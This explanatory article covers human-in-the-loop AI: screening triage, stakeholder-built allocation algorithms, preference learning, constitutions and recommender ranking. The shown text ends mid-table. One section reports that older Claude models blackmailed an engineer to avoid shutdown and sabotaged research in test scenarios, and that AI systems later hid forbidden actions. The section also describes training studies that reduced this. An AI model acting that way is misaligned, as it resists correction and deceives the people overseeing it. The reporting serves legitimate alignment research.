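# Human-in-the-loop AI: how people and algorithms share decisions

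## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop AI is artificial intelligence in which people take an active part in the system's decisions. For example, a radiologist may read a scan after software has scored it, or a programmer may approve a command before an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools) runs it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person has to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person has to authorize consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. All three senses are still in use, and much of the confusion about the phrase comes from mixing them.

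### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Suppose a hospital adds software that scores each mammogram for signs of cancer.

With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's decision takes effect. For example, software may score a scan, but no letter goes out until a radiologist has read the image and signed the result.

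With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, software sends out its results by letter while a radiologist monitors the list and can withdraw any result that looks wrong. The software keeps sending letters even if the radiologist goes home.

Under full automation, the system decides and acts on each case with no person involved, as when software clears a scan as normal and nobody looks at it. Hospitals are already close to this for the easiest scans. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist's review. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin et al., 2026) reviews eleven studies of software that identifies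 normal chest X-rays on its own. In the one large study that ran on the live flow of patients, the software set aside 54.8% of 575,549 images as normal.

The test of the absent radiologist is an informal version of a causal definition. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person in the loop as someone without whom the process yields no decision, and a person on the loop as someone who can redirect a process that otherwise keeps running. The paper points out that a well-known scale of automation levels treats this difference as just another small step. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. When nobody is paying attention, only the level-six computer acts.

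The labels "full automation" and "human in the loop" apply to decisions rather than machines, since the same software can be used both ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a Danish simulation in which the software cleared scans that scored below 5 out of 10, recalled women whose scans scored above 9.989, and left everything in between to two radiologists. Decisions at both ends of the scale were fully automated, while those in the middle had a human in the loop.

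Describing a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" doesn't guarantee that they do anything useful. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into in-, on- and out-of-the-loop types, but it counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the human supervision was so limited that it was nominal. It quotes the writer Peter W. Singer, who says that operators of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, have half a second to override it and that few are willing to try. Baum and Laux note that if a person in the loop clicks "approve" on every case, decisions still need that person's approval, but the person oversees nothing. They apply this distinction to European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a perfunctory signature may be enough to avoid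 the restriction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks for effective oversight of high-risk systems, and a well-prepared person on the loop may provide that better than a bored person in the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most deployed systems. In control engineering, sensors sent signals to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machinery, and a human operator could be part of that loop. A screening decision has no such return path, since information comes in from many places and a result goes out to a patient. They use "humanwashing" to mean talk of a human in the loop that makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. The complaint is fair, but the difference between a gate and a switch still holds because it doesn't depend on there being a loop. That difference also matters for where practice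 is heading. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners called the human in the loop today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

### Where a person can enter

Strictly, a person is in the loop only if they must act on the case at hand. But people also shape decisions long before and after they are made, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to operations and governance. In practice, people can enter the loop at five points.

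People set the goals. In a hospital, this can mean choosing the score below which software may clear a scan. In a Swedish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues review, researchers focused on workload and chose a cut-off that would let the software clear about half of all examinations. Researchers in an American simulation focused on missed disease and chose a cut-off that would keep the software from clearing any of the cancers that radiologists had caught in the validation data. However accurate the software was, people still had to choose which goal to start from.

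People supply the judgements used to train the software. For example, radiologists label old scans as showing cancer or not, and the software learns from those labels. A common way to reduce the labelling is active learning, in which the system selects the scans it classifies with the least confidence and people label only those.

People decide cases, as radiologists ordinarily do. They also approve or refuse actions that the system proposes, such as booking a biopsy or deleting a file. Approval has become the usual way to control AI agents.

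Finally, people correct results afterwards. If a weekly audit finds cancers that the software missed, the hospital lowers the cut-off or has the model retrained. According to Baum and Laux, such a review affects later decisions, not the one already made. A check counts as coming afterwards only if the decision has already taken effect, however much time has passed. If the hospital holds a day's results until someone has checked the batch, the check comes beforehand, because no letter has taken effect yet.

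Wilson and colleagues urge readers to ask whether the "human in the loop" helped train the system or takes part in its decisions, because learning loops do not exist to provide oversight. For example, a patient who knows that a company's annotators labelled a million scans still does not know who will check hers.

### Automation as a design choice

Ge Wang, who designs computer instruments at Stanford University, proposed in *Humans in the Loop* (2019), published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), that designers could treat automation as "the selective inclusion of human participation". People usually think of automation as removing the human from a task. Under Wang's approach, designers would ask at which steps a person's judgement or taste would improve the result.

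Wang criticizes the "Big Red Button", a system that takes an input, hides its workings and returns a finished answer. A user who dislikes the answer can only try a different input or rebuild the system. The user also has little control over degree, such as how much of Van Gogh's style to apply to a photograph of a cat. And the system takes over work that people often value doing for its own sake. One of Wang's students designed an alternative, a tool that rewrites legal documents in plainer language. A slider sets how much jargon remains, from the original text to a thoroughly colloquial version, so the user can compare the results.

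Nick Bryan, then Wang's doctoral student, worked on a harder case: splitting a finished recording into voice, guitar, bass and drums. After decades of attempts at a perfect algorithm, professional tools still gave imperfect results. Bryan's program lets the user draw rough marks on a picture of the sound to show where an instrument stands out. The algorithm separates the tracks, the user listens and draws again, and the process repeats. Wang reports that the program outperformed competing fully automated tools. The algorithm only had to make useful progress between the user's corrections, rather than get everything right at once.

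Wang suggests that such a hybrid can do no worse than full automation, since the person can always leave the machine alone. But this holds only if the person knows when to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues cite, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Bryan's user can hear at once whether the last correction helped, but a radiologist who overrules the software may not find out for months, if ever.

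### Whose loop it is

Wang's tools leave the user in charge, but many other systems called human-in-the-loop do not. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish a human in the AI's loop from an AI in the human's loop. A video recommender is an example of the first. People can correct what it shows, but the software weighs their feedback and chooses the next video, and there would be no recommender without it. An example of the second is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a painful knee, using software that flags the patient's diabetes and suggests reconsidering the prescription. The physician may change it or tell the system that the pain is acute and has to come first, and would still be treating the patient if there were no software.

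Designers have different concerns depending on whether the AI or the person is in charge. If the AI is in charge, they need to know how far to trust the people who advise it, since a prejudiced or hostile adviser can lead it to the wrong decision. The usual measures of accuracy are a reasonable test in this case. If the person is in charge, much depends on whether she understands the AI's output and how she interprets it, so the AI's accuracy alone is a weak test. Natarajan and colleagues want evaluations to measure the outcome of the whole process, such as patients' health, and what each component contributes to it.

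Both arrangements occur in breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the British GEMINI trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. A panel of senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked, only if the radiologists decided against recall and the AI flagged the scan for recall. The AI was therefore in the humans' loop. In the Danish simulation, the software processed every scan first and passed the uncertain ones to radiologists, so the humans were in the AI's loop. Both designs have a human in the loop in the strict sense, because radiologists must act on the uncertain scans, but Natarajan and colleagues are asking whose process it is.

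Some writers think humans should nearly always be in control. Russ Altman, in Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), wants human control to be the default, with autonomous systems used "only rarely under special circumstances". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's slogan, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*, is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop." Natarajan and colleagues are less sweeping, and their view is probably easier to follow in practice. They see human-led and AI-led arrangements as nested. Checking for drug interactions is well enough defined to automate, but the diagnosis around it is not. The division can also change over time. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes systems that start as assistants and control more of the decisions as they become agents.

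### Sharing a decision and judging the result

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic ways to share a single decision. The AI can advise while the person decides, as when software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to judge. The partners can divide the cases, so that software clears the plainly normal scans and radiologists read the rest. Or both can judge the same case separately, and a rule combines their judgements.

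Whether any of these works depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a radiologist alone scores 80 on a set of scans, the AI alone scores 90, and the two together score 86. This is augmentation, because the team does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, requires the team to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so this team does not achieve it. If H is the person's score, A the AI's and T the team's, augmentation means T > H and synergy means T > max(H, A).

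| Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 86 | yes | no |
| 80 | 90 | 93 | yes | yes |
| 80 | 70 | 84 | yes | yes |
| 80 | 70 | 76 | no | no |

When the person outperforms the AI, the two tests always give the same result, because a human-AI team that beats the person also beats the AI. The results can differ only when the AI is better, since the team may then beat the person but not the AI. The choice of test therefore matters more as AI improves, and a result that seemed a clear success with a weak model may be disputed with a strong one.

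The right yardstick depends on what the hospital could do instead. If the law requires a radiologist's decision, the alternative is the radiologist alone at 80, so 86 is a gain of six points. If the hospital could lawfully let the software decide, keeping the radiologist lowers the score by four points. A vendor can quote the gain and a critic the loss, and both will be accurate. In European screening, the standard to beat is usually two radiologists rather than one. The score may also leave out what the hospital cares about. In the studies pooled by Sossavi and colleagues, screening with AI found about as many cancers as screening with two human readers, but triage by software cut the initial human reads by 44–70%, a large saving in labour.

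### Why keep people in at all

The most obvious reason to keep a person in the loop is accuracy. A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that no system has on record, and Nalisnick and colleagues treat such private knowledge as a main source of possible synergy. Safety is a separate reason, since a person who doesn't improve decisions on average may still prevent a rare disaster. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and that no test before release can identify everything a flexible agent might do. Some decisions also depend on values, such as how much pain justifies the risk of a steroid, which a physician's software cannot look up.

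Keeping a person in the loop can strengthen or weaken accountability. Human Rights Watch objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because, after an unlawful killing, it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish a robot. A person who must authorize the strike can be held responsible for it. But Wilson and colleagues, drawing on the work of Ben Green, warn that nominal human oversight can let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the harm.

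Another reason to keep a person in the loop is that people value doing the work themselves. Wang cares about this reason most, and a score of 90 has no bearing on it. People still sing, for example, even though recordings have long given them better performances than their own.

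## Writing human values into a system's goals

People set a system's goals before it handles any cases, and those goals then apply to every case. Some goals can be written as one number, such as a hospital's cut-off for clearing scans, but others are harder to specify. A food charity wants to reach the neediest people and spare its drivers long trips, and a company that makes a chatbot wants it to help users without helping them hurt anyone. To turn such aims into software, developers have to choose whose values count, find out what those people want, settle their disagreements, encode the result and test whether the system behaves accordingly.

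### A charity's stakeholders build an algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens can no longer sell. A donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher picks an organization to receive the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it over. On a busy day, one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance fairness against driving time. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient shortens the drive but favours people who need it less. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the people affected settled this trade-off themselves over a year.

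The researchers counted donors, recipient organizations, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff as stakeholders. The 23 participants were all three employees who oversaw the matching and 20 people who answered an email to the charity's contact list. All but one were white, and none were clients of the pantries and shelters. The charity had no contact details for these clients, and the researchers reasoned that clients rarely know how the food reaches them, so staff of the recipient organizations represented their interests. Leaving clients out is a serious gap in a project about fairness to people short of food, and Lee and colleagues planned to include them in the next version.

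Each participant then built a model of their own preferences. The researchers drew eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago an organization last received a donation. In the first session, a web page showed participants two invented recipients at a time and asked which should get the food. They answered 40 to 50 of these questions. The software assumed that a participant's liking for a recipient is a weighted sum of the recipient's features, plus some random noise:

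U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + noise

It then searched for the weights β that best explained the answers. For example, someone who keeps choosing a poor neighbourhood 40 minutes away over a richer one nearby gets a large weight on poverty and a small one on travel time.

In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. In the third, they saw both models as graphs, without being told which was which, and learned how well each had predicted their answers to 50 new questions. Lee and colleagues report that of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model learned from comparisons and five chose their own rules. The learned models matched 56% to 94% of a participant's new answers.

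The method affected which values people expressed. One employee put travel time first when comparing options, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, but her written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. She chose the comparisons. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his written rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than individual cases. Developers therefore influence the result when they choose the elicitation method.

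The researchers combined the models using the Borda rule, a voting method. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose one voter ranks three pantries a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Pantry a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3 and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins. In the charity's system, the voters are the participants' models, which rank every eligible recipient each time a donation comes in.

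All but one participant thought that a group's share of the votes should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Members of a group shared its votes equally, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient representatives had 3. Participants gave staff the most influence because they thought staff knew the whole operation best, but staff's choices had also produced the lopsided distribution.

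Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68, the algorithm's 42, and random choices 32. The share of donations going to the half of the organizations that received least rose from about 5% to about 20%. The algorithm also chose recipients in poorer neighbourhoods, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip was shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. A replay of old data can't show whether the organizations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up to drive it, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

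Participants trusted the algorithm more afterward, and most also thought better of the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less because she had seen that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. An employee learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. Both discoveries depended on each person having a separate model that anyone could compare with the others.

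But these participants could only choose among recipients that the charity already served, using factors that the researchers had selected. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues more generally, using the example of algorithms that assign students to schools, that ranking a fixed set of options gives people an insufficient and unequal voice. A family that ranks five bad schools has no way to ask for a better one. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), based on a review of 80 papers and interviews with 12 of their authors, found that most projects consult people about particular settings but do not let them make the key design decisions.

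Models that vote for people also go out of date. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* describes how a participant may start by wanting food for their own neighbourhood and come to care about what is best for everyone. Their model, however, still votes according to their earlier priorities. Developers could consult everyone again each year, but *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations lead to nothing tangible.

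### Asking the public

Unlike a charity, the makers of a general chatbot can't list their stakeholders, so several have consulted samples of the public. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with a nonprofit on Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organizers kept rules that had support across the main opinion groups, left out those that divided the groups, and trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot replies. It compared their views with its own written specification and changed parts of the specification where the two differed. Both projects affected a document used in training, which is more than most consultations achieve, but the companies still decided how to use the answers.

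Anthropic's latest exercise was larger and less direct. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for it in late 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, 64% worried about job losses, and 56% worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Americans largely agreed on these matters across party lines, and 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

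Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. This is awkward for any company that collects the public's values and then interprets them itself. The survey also offered a fixed list of 17 hopes, and a developer can't work out how a chatbot should answer a frightened patient from the fact that people want cures for cancer.

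*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a closer parallel to the Pittsburgh project. Different groups would each contribute a model to a larger system, which would combine the models' rankings by the Borda rule. The researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally and did not try this shared control.

### Learning from comparisons

Eight factors may be enough to describe a food pantry, but nobody has a short list that describes a good answer to any question. Developers of chatbots therefore ask people to compare whole replies. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a separate neural network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

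P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two replies have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. As A's lead grows, its chance approaches 100%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The Pittsburgh researchers used a similar model with a different assumption about the noise in people's choices.

Training runs in two stages. In the first, the reward model starts with arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training software uses the formula to calculate the probability of the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen. In the second stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages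 the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise find odd replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In a common variant, developers skip the separate reward model and apply the same formula directly to the chatbot.

Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt reply, A, with a gentle one, B, and 70 choose A. Turning the formula round gives the score gap:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

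The raters may all be nearly indifferent, each choosing A seven times in ten if asked repeatedly. Or 70 of them may always want bluntness while the other 30 can't stand it. The gap is 0.85 in both cases because the formula uses only the share of choices, so it doesn't show whether the raters disagree. Giving everyone A would be harmless in the first case, but in the second it would fail the same 30 people every time.

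The second stage can make this worse. If the chatbot was equally likely to write A or B at the start, training pushes the odds of A over B towards exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing. With β = 1, the chatbot writes A 70% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the chatbot almost never writes B, the gentle reply.

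The method resembles the charity's vote more than it seems to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, this kind of training ranks replies as the Borda rule would. If the two voters who ranked three pantries compared every pair instead, b would win three of its four comparisons, a two and c one, which are exactly their Borda points. With only two options, the 70 also decide the outcome under the Borda rule. A developer who pools anonymous ratings can't see who lost, whereas the charity could, because it kept a model for each participant and showed how each group had ranked the winner. Recording who gave each rating, and asking the same people more than once, would at least let the developer distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones.

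### Written principles

Developers can also write a constitution, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on Claude's intended character, and other training is supposed to be consistent with it. Axios reports in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that an earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than situational judgement.

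A written set of principles has to be used in training before a model will follow it. In the original method, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes a reply, criticizes it against a principle, rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten version. Next, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace human ratings in training a reward model, as described above. People then contribute mainly by writing the principles, which makes their judgement easier to read and criticize than thousands of separate ratings. But someone, usually the company, has to settle any disagreements among them before the text is finished.

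A newer method teaches a model about a specification before training it on examples of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic documents that discussed the specification. Two models later trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. This makes sense, since examples seldom include the reason for the behaviour they show. A model that sees an assistant refuse to give out a stranger's address could learn to respect privacy or merely to avoid trouble.

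### Does the behaviour follow?

The most detailed public test of this kind of training followed a failure in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the scenarios, the model was working as an agent with tools, and it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

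The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in three kinds of test, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
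| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training examples that showed only the right action worked worst, even though their situations were nearly the same as the traps used in testing. Examples that also explained the action did far better. The most surprising result came from the advice set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed what to do. This set matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better than training on the traps in a broader audit of behaviour.

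To make the advice set, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. They also tried choosing training examples with Anthropic's existing reward model for human preferences. This worked even worse than choosing examples in which the AI had resisted the trap, apparently because the reward model did not measure good conduct well in such situations.

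In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for its results. But the trained models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had learned to describe Claude's character better than they had adopted it.

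Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

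The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalized poorly, and they tested their better methods on only a few invented scenarios, mostly with smaller models. They do not claim to have ruled out harmful behaviour elsewhere, or that the rest of training no longer needs sound rewards. Lindsey describes a wider range of behaviour, including what models did outside the laboratory. The experiments are good evidence that explaining the reasons works better than drilling the right actions, but weak evidence that a model will follow its constitution in a situation nobody thought to test.

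Developers have had more success with failures they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours. But each of these problems had a public benchmark, which many of the values in a constitution lack.

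### Wisdom as a design aim

Some researchers would aim for good judgement rather than a complete set of values. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a way of handling problems that calculation can't solve, because the situation is new or the goals can't be measured on one scale. People handle such problems partly with rules of thumb and partly by monitoring their own thinking, which includes recognizing the limits of what they know, weighing other people's perspectives and seeking advice. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI is especially weak at this monitoring, and that improving it would make systems safer and better at coping with unfamiliar situations.

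Knowing one's limits is the easiest part of wisdom to measure. One test is calibration, which means that answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Another is whether the model declines to answer when it should. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests this with questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Among the models of that year, larger ones were hardly better at declining, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models about 24% worse on average. Developers therefore have to train for this skill separately, because it doesn't come automatically with ability.

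Some evidence suggests that developers can train a model to defer to humans. Kutasov and colleagues produced training examples with ethical reasoning by giving the model temporary instructions. The best-performing instructions told it to admit uncertainty and argue openly against rules it found unjust, but leave the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. However, the researchers measured only whether the model fell for the test's trap. A test of advice-seeking would also need to check whether the model asks at the right moments, because people save no work if it asks about everything.

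Weighing perspectives is the hardest part to test. A developer can check whether a system represents a person's view correctly, as the Pittsburgh researchers did by comparing each model's predictions with its owner's answers. But there is no reference answer for how much each view should count. The charity's participants gave staff 46% of the votes, and a different group might reasonably have given them 20%, so any score for balance would depend on someone first deciding what balance means.

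### Fixed values and particular cases

All of these methods settle values in advance, so they can miss what matters in the case at hand. One employee of the Pittsburgh charity knew of a place that loved peaches and baked them into pies, which none of the eight factors could capture. The charity could add a factor for peaches, but the next case would depend on something else. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that developers of general models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they can't train on every situation in which a model might act badly. Teaching reasons instead of rules helps, but a model still can't apply a reason to a fact it hasn't been given.

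The usual reply is that people must therefore judge cases too. The charity's software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with their scores and the average ranking from each group of stakeholders, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants approved of this, though a few thought full automation would be more efficient. The shortlist also makes the dispatcher's job more manageable, since the charity had 380 eligible organizations in its database and a busy dispatcher has little time for any one donation.

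The reply is correct but incomplete, because the person who knows about the peaches may also have favourites. Case-by-case judgement had sent 70% of the food to 20% of the organizations, and the pantry director hoped that the algorithm would restrain it. The design offers some protection, because dispatchers can see when they are passing over the stakeholders' first choice. But the improvement from 68 to 42 on the Gini index came from a simulation in which the algorithm made every choice. Lee and colleagues had not yet put the system into use, so nobody knew how much of the gain would remain once dispatchers could overrule the algorithm. Most chatbots don't have even a check like the dispatcher's, since nobody reads their answers before they reach the user, whose own judgement they may influence.

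## Recommendation systems that keep people in the ranking

The food charity's software ranked recipients and left the choice to a dispatcher. A recommender system, which ranks items such as posts, products or articles for a user, usually has no person in that role. Social networks rank too many posts for anyone to approve each list, so in the strict sense the ranking is fully automated. People still influence it by choosing what the software may rank and the criteria it uses. In a few systems, they also decide which items may appear at all.

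### How a prediction becomes a value

A typical recommender first gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked. It then predicts how the user would respond to each one, turns those predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's ranker reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

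In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight designers give that action. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an insult aimed at a political party and an 8% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.21 to the insult's 0.13. If the weight of a reply is raised to 5, the insult ranks higher, with 0.45 to the photo's 0.25.

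The designers in this example may have wanted more conversation, and they never decided to promote insults. But the software has no measure of a good conversation, so it optimizes for the probability of a reply. Something similar seems to happen on X (formerly Twitter). 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users, which found that X's algorithm promotes posts that make people angry and that reactions, especially replies, make such posts more visible.

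Rankers also affect what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. Experiments that alter the feeds of a few thousand readers miss this effect because the people writing the posts are still responding to the old ranker.

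### Where people come in

On a news site, editors can choose the articles for the homepage and let software personalize their order. Apple News instead had editors choose its Top Stories and an algorithm choose its Trending Stories. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the two sections over two months. The editors used a more diverse and even mix of sources and chose more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment.

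Designers set the weights and can add aims unrelated to clicks. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) describes a news recommender whose designers added a preference for more dynamic lists, one of the newsroom's editorial values. Readers' habits changed accordingly, and the recommendations were no less accurate.

Users can tell a recommendation system what they want, for example by pressing "not interested". *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a system that offers suggested replies about the posts on screen and keeps a profile of what the user dislikes. The suggested replies accounted for 76% of users' interactions with the controls. On their own, the suggested replies got people to press more buttons but did not significantly improve the feed. Signs of bad experiences fell with the full system, which also removed or moved down posts that matched the user's dislikes.

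Finally, raters can judge items before a wider audience sees them. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, one of the few large systems of this kind with a human in the loop in the strict sense.

### Community Notes

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system selects which notes everyone sees, but it doesn't rank the posts themselves. No note appears until enough people have rated it.

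A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. X instead uses a model that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term i_u is higher for people who approve of nearly everything, so their approval counts for less. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint f_u by the note's viewpoint f_n, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term i_n is the support that remains after accounting for raters' generosity and shared politics. X shows a note if i_n is above a set threshold.

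The software infers viewpoints by finding the values that best explain who agreed with whom in past ratings. It has no record of anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, write that the viewpoints it infers closely match left and right.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to side A and 20% to side B, and two notes compete:

| | Helpful, side A | Helpful, side B | Average over all raters | Mean plus note term |
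|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

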